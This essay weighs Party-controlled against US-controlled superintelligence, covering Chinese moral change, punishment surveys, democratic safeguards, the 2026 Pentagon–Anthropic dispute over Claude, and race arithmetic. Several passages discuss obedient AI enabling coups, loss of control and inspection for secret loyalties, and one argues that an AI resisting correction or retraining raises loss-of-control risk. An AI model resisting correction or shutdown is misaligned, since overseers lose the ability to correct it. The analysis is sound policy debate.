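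Moral views in China have changed a great deal under Party rule, often because the Party changed them. Its 1950 marriage law banned concubinage and forced marriages, and a new criminal code in 1997 dropped the offence that police had used to prosecute gay men. A leader with a superintelligent adviser might reform faster, but only if he wanted to hear the case for reform. An obedient AI that found a convincing argument that the Party was mistreating animals or digital minds might never raise it unless somebody asked.

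OscarD's impression is that most recent moral innovation began in the West and spread to China later, if at all. This may reflect recent politics more than Chinese thought. One of his readers mentioned Mohism, a Chinese school founded in the fifth century BC that judged policies by whether they benefited everyone, more than 2,000 years before English philosophers developed utilitarianism. OscarD also cites charitable giving of 0.03% of GDP in China, the lowest of 24 countries, and 1.44% in the United States. He rightly gives these figures little weight. The same reader explained that scandals involving the Red Cross had discouraged people from donating, and that many Chinese expect families or the government to help those in need.

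Most Party members are not dogmatists either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about movements that are certain of their beliefs and willing to use any means, describes today's Party as pragmatic and technocratic. It guesses that 5% to 25% of the Party's 100 million members are true believers. It also cites a Pew analysis in which 40% of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. People with such varied private beliefs could have a real moral debate if the leadership let them.

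Moral views would therefore probably keep changing, but a handful of leaders would choose which changes to accept. They might choose well, but if they made a serious mistake, such as creating billions of digital minds that suffered, nobody else would be able to correct it.

### Chinese culture or one-party rule?

OscarD blames these problems on China's system of government rather than Chinese values, and cites Taiwan as evidence. Most Taiwanese have Chinese ancestry and share much of the mainland's culture. From 1949 to 1987 they also lived under martial law and a single ruling party, the Kuomintang, which was organised on Leninist lines and imprisoned or executed thousands of critics. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. These political changes happened within a generation, far too quickly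 for a change in culture to explain them.

Taiwan is a single case with an unusual history. Japan ruled it for fifty years, and after 1949 it depended on the United States, which pressed its leaders to reform. But Hong Kong's district elections in November 2019, when pro-democracy candidates won more than 80% of the seats, also suggest that many Chinese people want democracy when they can vote for it. In Singapore, where about three-quarters of citizens are ethnically Chinese, one party has governed since 1959 and remains popular. Chinese culture seems compatible with both democracy and long rule by one party.

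*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats the division of Korea as almost a natural experiment, because the two halves shared a culture, yet South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer than North Koreans. The essay attributes the gap to the North's ideology and others attribute it to the North's institutions, but both explanations give culture little role.

Not all mainlanders accept control as a matter of culture. For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, researchers in China combined a survey experiment with 50 interviews and found that people who learned more about the state's digital control supported it less. The effect was stronger for surveillance than for censorship, and strongest when people felt the measures targeted them personally. Some of the apparent support for surveillance in China may therefore come from people not knowing much about it. A government that wanted contented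 citizens would have good reason to hide how closely it watched them.

Taiwan is strong evidence that a Chinese society can be a liberal democracy, but the Kuomintang's decision to give up its monopoly on power there is only weak evidence that the Communist Party would ever do the same. The Kuomintang needed American support, faced an opposition that was increasingly hard to suppress, and had good reason to think it could win free elections, as it did in 1996. With an obedient superintelligence, the Communist Party would not need foreign support or struggle to suppress opposition.

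### A survey about eternal punishment

In the discussion of OscarD's post, one reader slightly preferred a Party-dominated future and pointed out that more people in the West believe God will punish sinners forever. Someone with that belief who controlled a superintelligence might try to build a real hell. A researcher replied that in a recent survey, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans.

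The survey comes from the same essay on fanaticism. Its researchers questioned 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They counted people as consistent only if they met all of these conditions:

- They agreed with a statement such as that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people.
- They chose "forever", the longest of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain.
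- They said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

For the statement about creating hell, the rates were 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. China's 19% was the bottom of the higher range, but it is still surprising for a country where most people are not religious.

The researchers used 1,084 of the responses, about a third. They excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded people whose answers contradicted each other, such as saying that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever. A stricter filter left 748 people and gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

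Random clicking cannot explain the Chinese figure. Someone who answered at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven and choose "forever" one time in 11, so they would count as consistent only about 4% of the time. But someone who rushed through the survey and picked the harshest answer each time would always count as consistent. Many respondents were inconsistent, since between 51% and 57% of people in the four non-Western samples agreed that we should create hell, but most of those who agreed did not meet the other conditions.

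The comparison between countries is weaker still. The researchers recruited their main British and American samples through one website, Prolific, and the Chinese sample through another, Positly. When they also recruited Americans through Positly, about 14% were atheist or agnostic, compared with 39% on Prolific, so the choice of website alone can change who answers. The translations may have altered the meaning of the questions. The samples were also small. If they were equal in size, each country would have about 180 people and a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so the gap between China and the United States could easily be chance.

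Punitive attitudes can also change. *Tight Cultures and Vengeful Gods* found that when social norms became stricter, people later quoted more of the Bible's punitive chapters. The study is about Christian belief, so it only suggests that the Chinese answers might reflect present conditions rather than permanent attitudes.

The Party's leaders would control the AI, and even an accurate survey of the Chinese public would not show what those leaders want. The Party has no doctrine of hell, and according to the essay, religious fanatics are a greater danger than secular ones. But the Party tortured many people under Mao, and a future leader could be crueller than Xi. Someone who judges futures by total welfare should worry about even a small chance of such a leader, because a ruler nobody could stop might cause enough suffering to outweigh everyone else's comfort.

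### People outside China

Most people do not live in China, and *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks what life would be like for non-citizens under each power's AI. The Party claims to serve the Chinese people, which gives them at least a nominal right to share in what its AI produces, but its doctrine gives foreigners no such right.

The people of Taiwan would probably lose most, because Beijing would govern them as its own citizens. They could expect roughly what happened in Hong Kong. Within a year of the national security law of June 2020, the authorities had arrested most of the leading opposition politicians and forced the main pro-democracy newspaper to close. Hong Kong is still rich, and people who avoid politics live much as they did before.

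Outside China, Beijing might rarely need to use force. If other countries ran their hospitals, power grids and factories on a Chinese superintelligence, Beijing could get its way by threatening to withdraw the service. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and within two months some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines. Countries can eventually find other suppliers of magnets, but they would have no alternative source of superintelligence if Beijing had prevented anyone else from building one.

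Exiles and foreign critics would be easier to reach. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrests of eight activists living abroad. An AI could trace thousands of such people, identify their contacts and help officials choose which relatives in China to pressure.

People in poor countries might gain a great deal. China supplied about two billion doses of Covid vaccine to other countries, though it sold most of them. With a superintelligence, it could give away new medicines, farming advice and teaching at little cost, and it would want the goodwill this earned. Such help could easily matter more to a family without a doctor than their government's freedom to disagree with Beijing.

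How much of this happened would depend on whether other countries had comparable AI. If they did, they could refuse Chinese services and protect exiles. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that in January 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave several powers in charge rather than one.

Foreigners could also live well on Earth but have almost no place in the long-term future. If Beijing alone decided who settled other planets and which digital minds to create, nearly everyone who ever lives might descend from Chinese citizens or from software the Party had approved. On OscarD's premises, that would matter only if it made those lives worse than the ones that might have existed instead. Someone who values the survival of other peoples might consider this the worst thing the Party could do to them, even if the Party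 never harmed any foreigners.

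## Would control by a democratic government be safer, and would that justify a race?

The best reason to prefer control by a democratic government is that voters, judges and journalists can force it to correct its mistakes, whereas nobody could force the Party to do so. But most of these safeguards depend on people whose work the government needs, and an obedient superintelligence could do much of that work.

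### Would democratic safeguards still bind the government?

An election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's chief election official to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and pressed his vice president to block the national result. Both men refused. Thousands of local officials run American elections, and they could keep running them even if the federal government replaced its own staff with AI. The greater danger would come after the count, because a president who wants to stay in office after losing needs soldiers and civil servants to go along with him, unless AI systems that obey him can do their jobs.

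Elections may also come too late. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that Americans can change direction every four years, and might well vote for radical redistribution if AI upended their livelihoods. That would help if the transition took a decade, but one president might preside over the whole transition if it took only two years.

Some democracies have escaped dictatorship partly by luck. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her government sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, many of them under pressure. She called an election in 1977 and lost. Historians disagree about why she called it, but one common explanation is that flatterers and a censored press had convinced her she would win. A leader with a superintelligence could have found out that she was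 likely to lose, and might not have called the election.

Courts have no soldiers, so they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. When the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes in 1974, he obeyed, and he resigned about two weeks later. The previous autumn, his attorney general and deputy attorney general had both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems running the Justice Department would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to. If these systems replaced most officials, judges could still rule against a president, but they would have few people to threaten with contempt of court.

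Journalists depend on insiders even more. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A government with fewer human employees would have fewer potential leakers, since developers are unlikely to build AI systems that contact newspapers.

Federalism might hold up better, because state governments have their own police, money and voters. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago against the governor's wishes, and he soon announced that he would withdraw the troops. But if only the federal government had a superintelligence, a state could do little against a president who ignored such a ruling. States would be in a much stronger position if they could use comparable AI.

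A peaceful transfer of power requires millions of officials and soldiers to start obeying someone new on the same day. Software could make this switch more reliably than people if it were built to obey whoever holds the office. But a president who handed over a superintelligence would be giving his rivals the means to keep him and his supporters out of power for good, so he would have far more reason to attempt an AI-enabled coup than any president so far.

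Democratic safeguards would probably last longest where they depend on people outside the central government. Safeguards that depend on central government staff would weaken as AI replaced those staff, so a democracy's present record is a better guide to how it would behave in the early years of superintelligence than in the later ones.

### Surveillance at home

The Snowden affair supports both sides of the argument. American officials had secretly collected Americans' phone records for years, with the approval of a court that met in secret. Once the public knew, an appeals court found the programme unlawful and Congress ended it, two years after Snowden's leak, whereas no Chinese court could have ruled against the Ministry of State Security in this way.

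American agencies can still learn a great deal about people without breaking the law. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive pointed out that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most of these records reveal little individually, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. Courts cannot easily stop this if Congress has never forbidden it.

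Sania and colleagues found that AI systems that enable authoritarian practices have many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Besides the Xinjiang platform, they studied systems such as Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. Under both kinds of government, for example, police reused data that other agencies had collected for ordinary administration, and rules did little to deter misuse. Systems run centrally by security agencies often escaped formal oversight. When many local bodies shared a system, it was hard to say who was responsible for it, which weakens the case for relying on federalism to prevent abuse.

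The study shows that democracies can build the tools, but it doesn't show that they use them in the same way or to the same extent. It covered only systems already in categories such as surveillance and predictive policing, and deliberately set aside differences in scale and impact. No democracy has used licence-plate readers to send large numbers of people to camps, as the authorities in Xinjiang did with their platform.

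### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude models. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

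On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and remarked that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

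The department had its own democratic argument. Its spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise objected to a supplier of vital military AI keeping control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. But a promise to stay within the law is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI is changing what a government can do much faster than Congress is changing the legal limits.

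Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the second law required malice by the supplier. The majority accepted as reasonable the Department of War's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

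The majority also excused the department's failure to hear Anthropic properly before acting, citing the urgency of national security and the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

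Much of this would be unthinkable in China. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. In November, with the dispute still unresolved, the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Ant Group, by contrast, lost its share sale because Jack Ma had criticized Chinese regulators.

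But Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the government of AI. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. One company's refusal may change little if its competitors are willing to help. The appeals ruling may matter more in the long run. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the uses of AI that would most reduce a government's dependence on people, and the judges let the department exclude a model partly because it might refuse to help. In a race for superintelligence, the government could claim at least as much urgency as it did over Iran.

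### People outside the United States

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Most American safeguards also leave out foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections and can rarely sue over what the US government does abroad.

The United States has used force abroad far more often than China in recent decades. In 2003 it invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist, and well over 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed. Voters re-elected President Bush the next year. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, reportedly with help from Claude, and within weeks the United States was at war with Iran. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress last did so in 1942.

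The United States has a more encouraging record with defeated enemies. After 1945 it occupied Japan and had almost complete power over it. It imposed a democratic constitution, paid for much of the recovery and ended the occupation in 1952, though it kept military bases. But the United States also wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and a government with a decisive strategic advantage would not need allies. The occupation therefore shows that a democracy can give power back, but not that it would if it had such an advantage.

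World opinion currently favours China slightly. Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries in 2025 whether they approved of each power's leadership.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval, 2024 | 39% | 32% |
| Median approval, 2025 | 31% | 36% |
| Median disapproval, 2025 | 48% | 37% |

In NATO countries, approval of American leadership fell by 14 points to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*. These surveys predate the war with Iran and don't measure whom people would trust with a superintelligence. Median approval of American leadership across countries, which dropped eight points in Trump's first year back in office, could rise again under his successor. The median also gives a small country the same weight as India. But the figures make it hard to claim that the rest of the world wants either government to win, since median approval was below 40%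 for both.

### When would any state deserve more trust?

A government deserves more trust if no single person can direct its superintelligence. The United States does not apply this limit to nuclear weapons, since its president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. For AI, the law could require both the president and Congress to approve changes to the system's basic instructions. Congress, the courts and the states could also have comparable systems of their own, so they would not have to rely on the president's. Divided control would slow decisions in a crisis, and the additional systems would give thieves more copies to steal.

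Outside inspectors could check that the government kept to such rules. They would need access to the system's instructions and logs, and to the training process so they could look for secret loyalties. Citizens might be satisfied with inspectors from their own courts or legislature, but foreigners would want their own inspectors too. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missile sites for 13 years. Inspecting an AI would be harder than counting missiles, because a small change to a model can matter enormously and close access could teach a rival how to build one.

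AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. This would restore some of the resistance that human officials now provide. If a president tried to ignore an election result, an AI's refusal to help could do more to prevent it than the objections of civil servants who have no power.

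However, a law-abiding AI is only as good as the law, and in China it would help suppress "subversion". In the United States, a president's lawyers can often find an argument that what he wants is legal, so the AI would need to give judges' views more weight than theirs. The dispute over Claude also shows that officials may treat a model's ability to refuse as a defect. An AI that resisted correction whenever it thought its orders were unlawful would make loss of control more likely. A safer AI would decline to take part but let people retrain it or shut it down. The president could then have it retrained until it agreed, unless someone else also had to approve the retraining.

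Finally, the law could limit what the executive does in an emergency. It could make special powers expire within weeks unless the legislature renewed them, and require human officers to carry out arrests and any use of force against citizens. Such limits work only if the legislature is willing to enforce them. American presidents have kept a national emergency over Iran in force since 1979.

The United States meets these conditions in part, but mostly through institutions it created for human officials. China barely meets them, and the Party's claim to lead everything rules out truly divided control. An American government therefore seems the safer controller for now, at least for its own citizens. That advantage could shrink quickly if Washington automated its security services before it had rules for them.

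### The case for a democratic lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that democracies must reach superintelligence first. He thought that even a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive, so a dictator who got there first could impose his rule on everyone. He also thought a large lead would improve safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to solve an alignment problem, while a country two months ahead could not.

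In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep it from their adversaries for as long as possible. The coalition would then be strong enough to deter attack, and could offer a share of the benefits to countries that agreed to support it. By his account, Anthropic has since given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Party. But the chip controls he supports also help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. He has remained concerned about democracies themselves, and in a January 2026 essay quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

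A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival, for example by restricting chips, or by speeding up its own work. Slowing the rival does not directly require anyone to test a model less carefully, although the rival may respond by taking more risks. Most of the danger comes from speeding up, so someone can support chip controls and still oppose a race.

In his point about safety, Aschenbrenner assumes that whoever is ahead would use the lead to make AI safer. But the closest competitor of an American laboratory is usually another American laboratory. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI might overtake it long before DeepSeek did, so a national lead gives no single company much time. The government would have to make all the American laboratories slow down together.

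### The case against a race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that a race to superintelligence is more like a suicide race, because both sides lose if either finishes before anyone knows how to control the result. He wanted each country to set binding safety standards for its own companies out of self-interest, as governments already do for medicines. Companies could still build powerful tools for particular tasks, so a country could keep most of the benefits of AI.

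MIRI is more pessimistic. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever government had ordered it. MIRI therefore wants a halt by international agreement, and its memo on China cites some earlier signs that Beijing might join one. In October 2023, for example, China's foreign ministry supported setting up an institution within the United Nations to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework as soon as possible.

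None of the official statements that MIRI quotes commits China to stopping anything, and a country that is behind has a reason to call for common rules. The talks between Washington and Beijing could lead to a firmer commitment, but promises alone would not be enough. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because training a frontier model currently takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Monitoring would become harder if developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

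Supporters of racing reply that China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. It probably would, to some extent, but Chinese laboratories have learned a great deal from American models, so they might also slow down if there were less to copy. A pause of a few months would therefore shrink the American lead less than one might expect, though a pause of several years could eliminate it.

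Tegmark and Aschenbrenner agree that losing control would be a disaster. They disagree mainly about how likely it is and whether a race would make it much more likely.

### How much extra risk would a race be worth?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these judgements fit together. Suppose a future led by democracies is worth 1, one led by the Party is worth 0.6, and one in which people lose control of AI is worth 0. Without a race, democracies have a 60% chance of leading, and there is a 90% chance of avoiding loss of control. A race raises the chance of a democratic lead to 80%, but lowers the chance of avoiding loss of control to an unknown figure, *s*.

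Expected value without a race = 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.756

Expected value with a race = *s* × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.92 × *s*

The race is worthwhile only if 0.92 × *s* is more than 0.756, so *s* must be above about 82%. That means racing must lower the 90% by less than about 8 percentage points. This limit depends heavily on how bad a Party-led future would be.

| Value of a Party-led future | Lowest acceptable *s* | Largest acceptable fall from 90% |
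|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than losing control) | 51.4% | 38.6 points |
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 67.5% | 22.5 points |
| 0.3 | 75.3% | 14.7 points |
| 0.6 | 82.2% | 7.8 points |
| 0.9 | 88.2% | 1.8 points |

Someone who expects permanent tyranny and someone who expects a richer version of present-day China can therefore agree about everything else and still disagree about racing. On OscarD's premises, the Party-led future would be near the top of the table, since he thinks it would waste most of what humanity could achieve. But a democracy could also waste much of that potential. Suppose a democratic lead had a one-in-four chance of turning into a dictatorship no better than the Party's. The expected value of a democratic lead would then drop from 1 to 0.9, and the largest acceptable fall from 7.8 points to about 6.4.

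The effect of racing on who leads matters even more. If a race raised the chance of a democratic lead only from 60% to 65%, the limit would be about 2 points. This smaller gain may be more realistic, because American companies are already ahead. People who are more worried about losing control should accept less extra risk. If the chance of avoiding loss of control were 50% without a race, the limit would be 4.3 points instead of 7.8. People who hold that view also usually expect a race to do more damage.

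The calculation leaves out war. A government that feared permanent defeat might bomb its rival's data centres, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In the table's 0.6 case, the largest acceptable fall would shrink from 7.8 points to 3.5 if racing also added a 5% chance of a war that destroyed everything of value.

It also assumes that one side leads and decides everything. If several countries controlled comparable systems, the difference between a democratic lead and a Chinese one would matter less, but more governments could lose control of their systems or fight each other.

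It also doesn't allow for an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to go slowly, and this raised the chance of avoiding loss of control to 95% without changing who was likely to lead, the expected value would be about 0.80. Racing would then do better only if it kept *s* above roughly 87%. An agreement might fail, but countries can try for one before they race, and doing so is much harder once each side believes it is about to win.

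The calculation also assigns a democratic-led future the same value with or without a race. To race, a government might take over laboratories, keep their work secret, and weaken the courts and inspectors that could slow it down. It could then reach superintelligence first but with fewer of the safeguards that made it the better controller, and the future it led would be worth less than 1.
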